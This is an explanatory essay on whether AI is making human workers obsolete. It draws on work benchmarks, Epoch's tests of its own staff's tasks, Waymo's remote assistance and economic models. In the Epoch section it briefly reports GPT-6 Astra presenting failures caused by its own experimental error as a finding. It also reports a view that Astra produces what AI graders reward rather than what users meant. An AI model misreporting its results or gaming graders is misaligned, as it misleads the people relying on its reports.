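The coding company Cognition designed FrontierCode around the maintainer's decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct code is now the minimum and that the harder question is whether models can write good code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that an agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. Hidden tests check that the change works, and criteria written by a maintainer cover points such as whether it breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions. In October 2026 Cognition launched a second version, FrontierCode 2.0, that is harder to max out. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

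### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, so the study was small, but the graders knew what they would expect from a colleague. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an earlier attempt by researcher Anson Ho to hand his tasks to AI agents. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

The larger study began with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. Each model then had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

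Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores in the October results. On average, the work of each met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. Every task still needed a person to find and fix the mistakes, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

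Epoch published results for newer models on 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model that independently met each of a task's ten requirements 82% of the time would meet all ten only 14% of the time.

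Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. An organisation might hire a contractor for that job and be satisfied, so whether AI can do the work depends partly on whose work it has to match.

The models' research failed in ways that automatic tests could easily miss. The models reused existing ideas when they should have produced new ones, stuck with their first attempt, and struggled to tell which of their findings mattered. In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what those models could do. This one mistake made the project's conclusion worthless, even though the experiment ran and the analysis followed from the data.

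In a design task from the same round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it put so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to see the point. Epoch's own designer made a simple chart.

People could catch many of these errors by reviewing the work, but AI reviews its own work less reliably. In the November study, models preferred their own output to better work by people. In the 20-step calculation, a reviewer that overlooks the same things as the worker would catch few of the errors.

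The study is limited because Epoch's staff were judging whether AI could replace them, and because a new employee might also fail to produce finished work on the first attempt without asking questions. Its evidence is most convincing on the specific faults, which readers can assess for themselves. Epoch has already partly automated basic chart-making, a task it removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

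### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Standard | Best result given here |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | As good as a professional's work, in the view of experts | 83% of comparisons (March 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Good enough for a maintainer to merge | 49.1% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | As good as the freelancer's work, for a paying client | 15.8% of projects (July 2026) |
| Epoch's own work | Everything Epoch expects from an employee | 82% of requirements, but no complete task (November 2026) |

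The kind of work probably accounts for most of the gap between AI's 83% on GDPval and its 15.8% on the RLI. Both compare AI's work with a professional's, so the standard alone can't explain the gap, and the models' dates don't either, since the lower score belongs to a newer model. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* counts 72 types of file in the RLI's projects, including 3D models and architectural drawings, compared with 24 in GDPval. Bing Liu, who directs research at Scale AI, told Tech Brew in 2025 that agents did well at writing reports and solving software problems but struggled with complicated tools and ambiguous briefs. So the RLI's low rate is a better guide to the prospects of animators and architects than to those of people who mainly write documents.

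RLI projects also take about twice as long on average, according to Neurohive. Length itself may matter less, since success fell slowly as tasks got longer in the study by Mertens and colleagues. Long projects tend to involve more files, tools and decisions that nobody wrote down, which may be what makes them difficult.

AI models do better when they are told clearly what to do. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well on defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Mowshowitz finds the same contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

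He also thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user meant. If so, a company that relies on AI to grade AI work could overestimate how much it can safely hand over. Human graders have weaknesses too, such as differing tastes, but a model has had less opportunity to learn how to please a particular client or editor.

Very low scores often reflect how hard the designers made the test. The College Fix reports that every agent scored 0% on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, a Berkeley test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) deliberately covers fields where advanced AI would be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and the best model scored only 12% when the benchmark launched. These tests leave plenty of room to measure progress, but a score of 12% doesn't mean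 that AI can do 12% of the economy's work.

### Where AI needs little help

Some programming projects now run for weeks without a person. In Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark, an AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that one run had lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The best model solved 56% of the tasks. This work suits AI because the original program defines what the new one should do, and the AI can compare the two repeatedly.

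Much of software development lacks such a reference. When AI finds a security flaw, for example, somebody has to check that the fix doesn't break something else. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages.

Driverless taxis are the clearest example outside the office, because the AI does the whole drive. In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. The job has a well-defined goal, and Waymo limits where its cars go.

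People still support the cars from a distance. When a car's software can't clearly resolve a situation, such as a blocked road, it can request advice from a remote assistant. The software factors in the advice but continues to drive the car. Waymo told a US senator in February that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Other people clean, charge and repair the cars, and collect any that get stuck.

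Having one assistant for every 43 cars takes far fewer people than having a driver in each, but it works only if the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out thousands of traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood still at junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

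## What would confirm or refute the claim that humans are obsolete?

The remote assistants whom Waymo's cars waited for during the San Francisco power cut may have added nothing but delay. The people who clean, charge and repair the cars are another matter, because without them there would soon be no service. Someone who says that AI has made human beings obsolete could be thinking of either kind of work, and could also mean any of four things:

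- AI can do any task that a person can do.
- AI can do those tasks more cheaply than a person.
- People add nothing to a team that includes AI.
- A group that relies on human judgement loses to a group that relies on AI.

Humans are obsolete in the strict sense if teaming them with AI adds nothing of value to important work that AI can do alone. Ajeya Cotra uses the term "obsolescence regime" for the situation in which relying on human judgement means losing. She explains in *What we're doing here* that she started her newsletter to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions.

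Any of these claims can be true while another is false. An AI that could do every task might be too expensive to use for most of them. A cheap and excellent AI might still make mistakes that a colleague would notice. On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a group of ten people. Seven expected AGI by 2030, and eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. Cotra found this puzzling, but the two forecasts are consistent if people keep finding paid work that nobody bothers to automate, even though AI could do it.

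In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring how much output a field would lose if all the people in it vanished. She names three thresholds. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can produce anything by itself, "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units, and people alone would produce 40. AI that would produce 5 units alone has reached adequacy, at 40 it reaches parity, and above 100 it reaches supremacy.

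Cotra thinks that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still eliminate all of its output. Tractors have multiplied what farmers can grow, but a farm without any people would produce nothing. She thinks AI research is the most likely exception. She expects AI to become adequate there within a couple of years, and would not be totally shocked to learn that it already had.

### Horses and tractors

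Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had on farms before tractors replaced them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in America rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches, but fell to three million by 1960. Anyone who had inferred in 1900 that horses would always find new work would have been wrong. For the same reason, the fact that workers survived earlier machines is weak evidence about a machine that can do everything they do.

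According to Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), the number of horses fell once an extra horse was no longer worth its feed and care. Whether the same could happen to people depends on several differences between people and horses.

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *The race between machines and humans*, point out that people can take up new and more complex tasks and horses couldn't, a difference Leontief had neglected. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) finds very little in Leontief's 1982 essay about how technology creates new industries. American employment has risen from about 100 million to more than 160 million since he wrote. But new tasks protect people only while people learn them sooner or better than AI does. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, argues that the comparison with horses depends entirely on the assumption that "AI will eventually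 be a perfect substitute". Anyone who accepts that assumption hardly needs the comparison to conclude that humans will become obsolete.

People also want some things done by other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention plays, sport, and the bartender whose regulars come partly for the company. They consider this preference the biggest barrier to a fully automated economy.

People also have power that horses lack, because they can own shares, vote and revolt. Leontief recognised this, and *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) recalls his joke that horses might have won money from Congress if they could vote. This power could keep people prosperous, for example through dividends, even if employers had no use for them.

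The cost of living also complicates the analogy with horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* raises the possibility that AGI would lower costs far more broadly than the tractor did. Tractors didn't make a horse much cheaper to keep, but AI might make food, medicine and housing cheaper, so that a low wage would buy more.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't protect

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. It implies that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest.

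Suppose a law firm has one AI system and can't get another. In an hour, the AI can draft 12 contracts or hold 4 client interviews, while a lawyer can draft 1 contract or hold 2 interviews. In the time one interview takes, the AI could draft three contracts, but a lawyer could draft only half of one. The firm has to hold four interviews an hour and sells contracts for $30 each. If the AI holds the interviews, it has no time left to draft contracts. If two lawyers hold them, the AI can draft 12 contracts, worth $360. Each lawyer therefore adds $180 an hour, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

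Now suppose that anyone can rent another copy of the AI for $10 an hour. The four interviews would cost the firm $10 without any lawyers, so it won't pay the two of them more than $5 an hour each. The lawyers still have a comparative advantage in interviews, and nothing about their skill has changed. In general,

highest wage = hours of AI time that an hour of human work saves × price of an hour of AI time

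If a lawyer's work saves half an hour of AI time, the lawyer can be paid at most $180 for it when AI time costs $360 an hour, and at most 50 cents when it costs $1 an hour. Comparative advantage explains which work people should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

The fall from $180 to $5 is less drastic than it looks, though. Competition would push the price of a contract down to the AI's cost of drafting one, about 83 cents, so an hour's pay would still buy six contracts, as it did before. The lawyer is worse off only when buying things that AI hasn't made cheaper. If rent and food still cost $60 a day, paying for them now takes 12 hours of work.

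### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, works out what this would mean for a whole economy. He and Acemoglu previously argued that new tasks would protect workers, but here he assumes that AGI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

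Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food and advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps, he suggests, academic economics. Only bottleneck work has to expand for growth to continue indefinitely. His main result is that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task, the amount done would stay nearly fixed while everything else grew, and this would hold back the economy.

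Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, a person's labour is worth the computing power it saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of it. Total wages are *A* × *H*, and the labour share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). If *A* is $1 and *H* is 100 units, wages stay the same while their share shrinks:

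| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 units | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 units | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

People may keep supplementary work, but only because so many of them want to do it that their pay stays below the cost of automating it.

Wages as a whole still don't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Employers outside would have to pay at least as much. This argument assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce. If workers also needed scarce land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it, and their zone might fail. Restrepo thinks AI would also help to expand the supply of both. Even if he is right about wages as a whole, some workers could lose heavily.

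To show how far the labour share could fall, Restrepo compares computers with brains. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for one brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, a 2023 figure. On those numbers, eight billion brains had between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers, so the labour share would not vanish soon. But AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a job, just as a cheap calculator doesn't have to imitate one to do long division better than anyone. Where AI needs much less computing than a brain, the ceiling on wages is lower and takes effect sooner.

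Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes its effects possible to analyse. The definition's most disputable assumption is that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. Restrepo asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor for the sake of bedside manner. A parent probably wouldn't, but the argument is less convincing for football or friendship, where the person is part of what people want. If people always spent 10% of their income on things that only other people could provide, labour would keep at least a tenth of income, however much computing power was available.

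### Do people still add anything to a team?

Trials can test the strict claim directly by comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The combination beats AI alone if people fix more errors than they introduce. Suppose AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a doctor overrules it in 15. If 5 of those changes fix errors and 10 spoil correct answers, the team gets 85 right. If the doctor instead overrules it in 7 cases, fixing 5 errors and spoiling 2 correct answers, the team gets 93 right.

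Chess shows how that balance can change even when the rules stay the same. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines. Garry Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with computers could matter more than skill at chess. In a similar tournament in 2014, mixed teams won 53 games and computers alone won 42. Engines are now so strong that Cotra calls the human partner "pure deadweight". The team can still draw against an engine, but only if the person accepts every move the computer suggests. In top correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw. Chess is unusually easy to judge, however, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

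The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but they did better than people without AI.

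Within that average, combining people and AI tended to help where people were better than AI, and adding people tended to hurt where AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, AI 73% and the combination 69%. People who know a subject well seem to be better at judging when to trust AI. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results involved creative work. Most of the experiments used AI much weaker than today's, so if adding people still hurts where AI is better, it should now hurt in more kinds of decision.

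Later medical trials had broadly similar results. In a trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors therefore gained little from using a model that did better on its own. In a second trial, of 92 doctors deciding how to treat patients, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was uncertain enough that the doctors could have raised or lowered its score by seven points.

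In both trials, someone had already examined the patient and written down the facts. That step mattered in an Oxford study of about 1,300 members of the public. Given a complete description of a case, the models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. When people described the same case to a model in their own words, they identified one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without AI. Some left out important symptoms, and others misread the answer. People and models did badly together, but removing the person isn't an option when that person is the patient. A model might fix the problem by asking better questions, as a good doctor does.

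Trials in working clinics usually can't show whether the clinician is necessary. At 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant that warned of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without it. These results show that AI helps clinicians, but neither study had patients whom AI treated or screened alone, so they can't show how much the clinicians contributed.

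In mathematics, a team of people and AI can't go wrong in the same way, because a proof checker such as Lean rejects an invalid step whether a person or a machine suggested it. People can still slow the work down. In late 2025, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that hints from an expert could improve its results considerably. The proofs of 2026 suggest that AI needs such hints less often, but a single proof has no comparison group. A proper trial would give the same open problems to AI alone and to AI with mathematicians, allow both the same time and computing power, and count what each proved.

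### When human judgement loses

Human review can improve every decision and still leave a company earning less than its competitor. Suppose a trading firm's AI makes 100 decisions a day, each earning $10 on average. A rival has a manager review every decision, which raises the average to $12 but limits the firm to 20 decisions a day. Over 250 days, the AI-run firm earns $250,000 and its rival earns $60,000. The rival comes out ahead only if its manager prevents a large loss, such as a $200,000 mistake that would leave the AI-run firm with $50,000.

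Some writers expect companies in most industries to replace human workers because AI will be faster and cheaper. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, imagines fully automated companies driving rivals that insist on keeping human workers out of business. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that strict human oversight could make a firm uncompetitive, since AI can be copied for the price of the computing power while a human expert takes years to train. It adds that expecting capable AI could lead people to invest less in human skills, which would make replacing workers more attractive. These arguments about incentives are plausible, but no industry has yet gone through the whole process.

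People could also remain essential for physical work after their judgement had become a handicap. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines AI running a society through people with cameras and earpieces who do exactly as they are told. He roughly guesses that such a society would need tens of millions of workers, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are spread all over the world. To replace those workers completely, robots would need hands as good as ours and would have to work for years without constant repair. Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI will be able to sustain itself without people within 20 years. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, because she considers robots' brains a bigger obstacle than their bodies.

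### What each side predicts

The alternative to obsolescence is complementarity, in which AI makes people's remaining contribution more valuable. Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can solve. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* advises people to build skills that complement AI, such as taste and judgement. Obsolescence and complementarity predict different things, at least in the long run.

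| Observation | If people are obsolete | If people remain complements | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in exposed jobs | Falls towards the cost of using AI | Rises for people with complementary skills | No collapse; the clearest change is less hiring of the young |
| People leave a process | Output holds steady or rises | Output falls | Output stops in every major sector; little is lost in chess and some programming |
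| A person joins an AI's work | Quality stays the same or drops | Quality improves | Mixed; often worse where AI is already better |
| Firms without staff | Take markets from staffed rivals | Stay rare or small | No large example |
| Groups that let AI decide | Beat groups that rely on people | Lose to mixed groups | True in chess; untested in most industries |
| Labour share | Falls fast while output soars | Holds steady or drifts | 52.7% in America, a record low after a slow decline |

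The row on removing people deserves the most weight, because it is closest to the strict claim. A company could test this by giving AI sole charge of some branches for a year, leaving comparable branches with mixed teams, and judging both by customers and profits. Obsolescence would be confirmed if AI did at least as well alone in most kinds of important work, but one important kind in which people reliably help is enough to refute the universal claim. Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work provide several such examples, since no model met the standard on any task without help.

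In an early trial in 2025, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and people still had to restock the shelves. The model was far weaker than today's, so the result matters less than the method, which anyone could repeat with a current model and a larger business. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* lists similar signs, observed productivity gains and automated decision-making, among Cotra's indicators of explosive growth.

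### Signs that mislead

Law and custom can keep people in jobs that no longer need them. After diesel engines replaced steam, American railways went on employing firemen for decades, although there was no coal to shovel. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949, so its petrol stations employ attendants, which most other states do without. A licensing rule could require a doctor's signature on every AI diagnosis long after doctors had stopped improving them. Employment would still look healthy, and only a trial comparing diagnoses with and without the signature would show whether the doctors made a difference.

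Staff numbers can mislead in the other direction. About four in five American businesses have no employees, because they consist of a self-employed owner. A company could also dismiss its whole staff and buy the same work from contractors. Conversely, a business that ran itself might still list a person on paper, since Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human.

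Pay in a profession can rise just before it falls, because when AI can do all but the last of the profession's tasks, the people who can do that task become scarce and expensive. In Restrepo's model, if better algorithms then suddenly automate that task, their pay drops to the cost of the computing power that replaces them. High pay for radiologists in 2025 is therefore consistent with AI continuing to complement their work, but also with AI being about to automate the last task that requires them. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to track how quickly AI is improving at the remaining tasks.

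A fall in the labour share is also ambiguous. The share can fall because a few dominant companies raise their prices, because factories move abroad, or because firms invest more in machines that have nothing to do with AI. It can also fall while wages rise, as long as profits rise faster. A slow decline like the one since 2000 is therefore weak evidence that humans are obsolete. If total pay stood still while output grew by 10% a year, the American share would drop from 52.7% to about 20% within a decade, which the usual explanations would not easily account for.

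Even a real experiment in removing people can mislead if it happens overnight. Offices rely on staff to remember things like which supplier is unreliable or why a form has an odd box. AI that replaced them might fail within a week because it lacked that knowledge, but do the work well after six months of learning it.

### Being needed and being worth something

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* quotes the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who asks what place people will have when AI can do everything better. The table gives evidence on the economic part of the answer. Restrepo's model implies that people could earn as much as before, yet half of them could stop working with little effect on the economy. Work has given many people the sense that others would miss them, and Restrepo thinks it would no longer do so with AGI.

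That would be a real loss, but the people who suffered it would still matter for other reasons. Babies produce nothing, and neither do many people in their nineties, but they are looked after whatever the labour share is. Horses did badly after the tractor because their owners had valued them mainly for their work. Leontief himself pointed out that Adam and Eve lived well in Paradise without working. Whether people would live well without being needed depends on who owns the machines and who can vote. Whether they would find enough to do is a separate question, but chess players seem to manage, although they have had nothing to teach the machines for years. Chess.com passed 200 million members in 2025.
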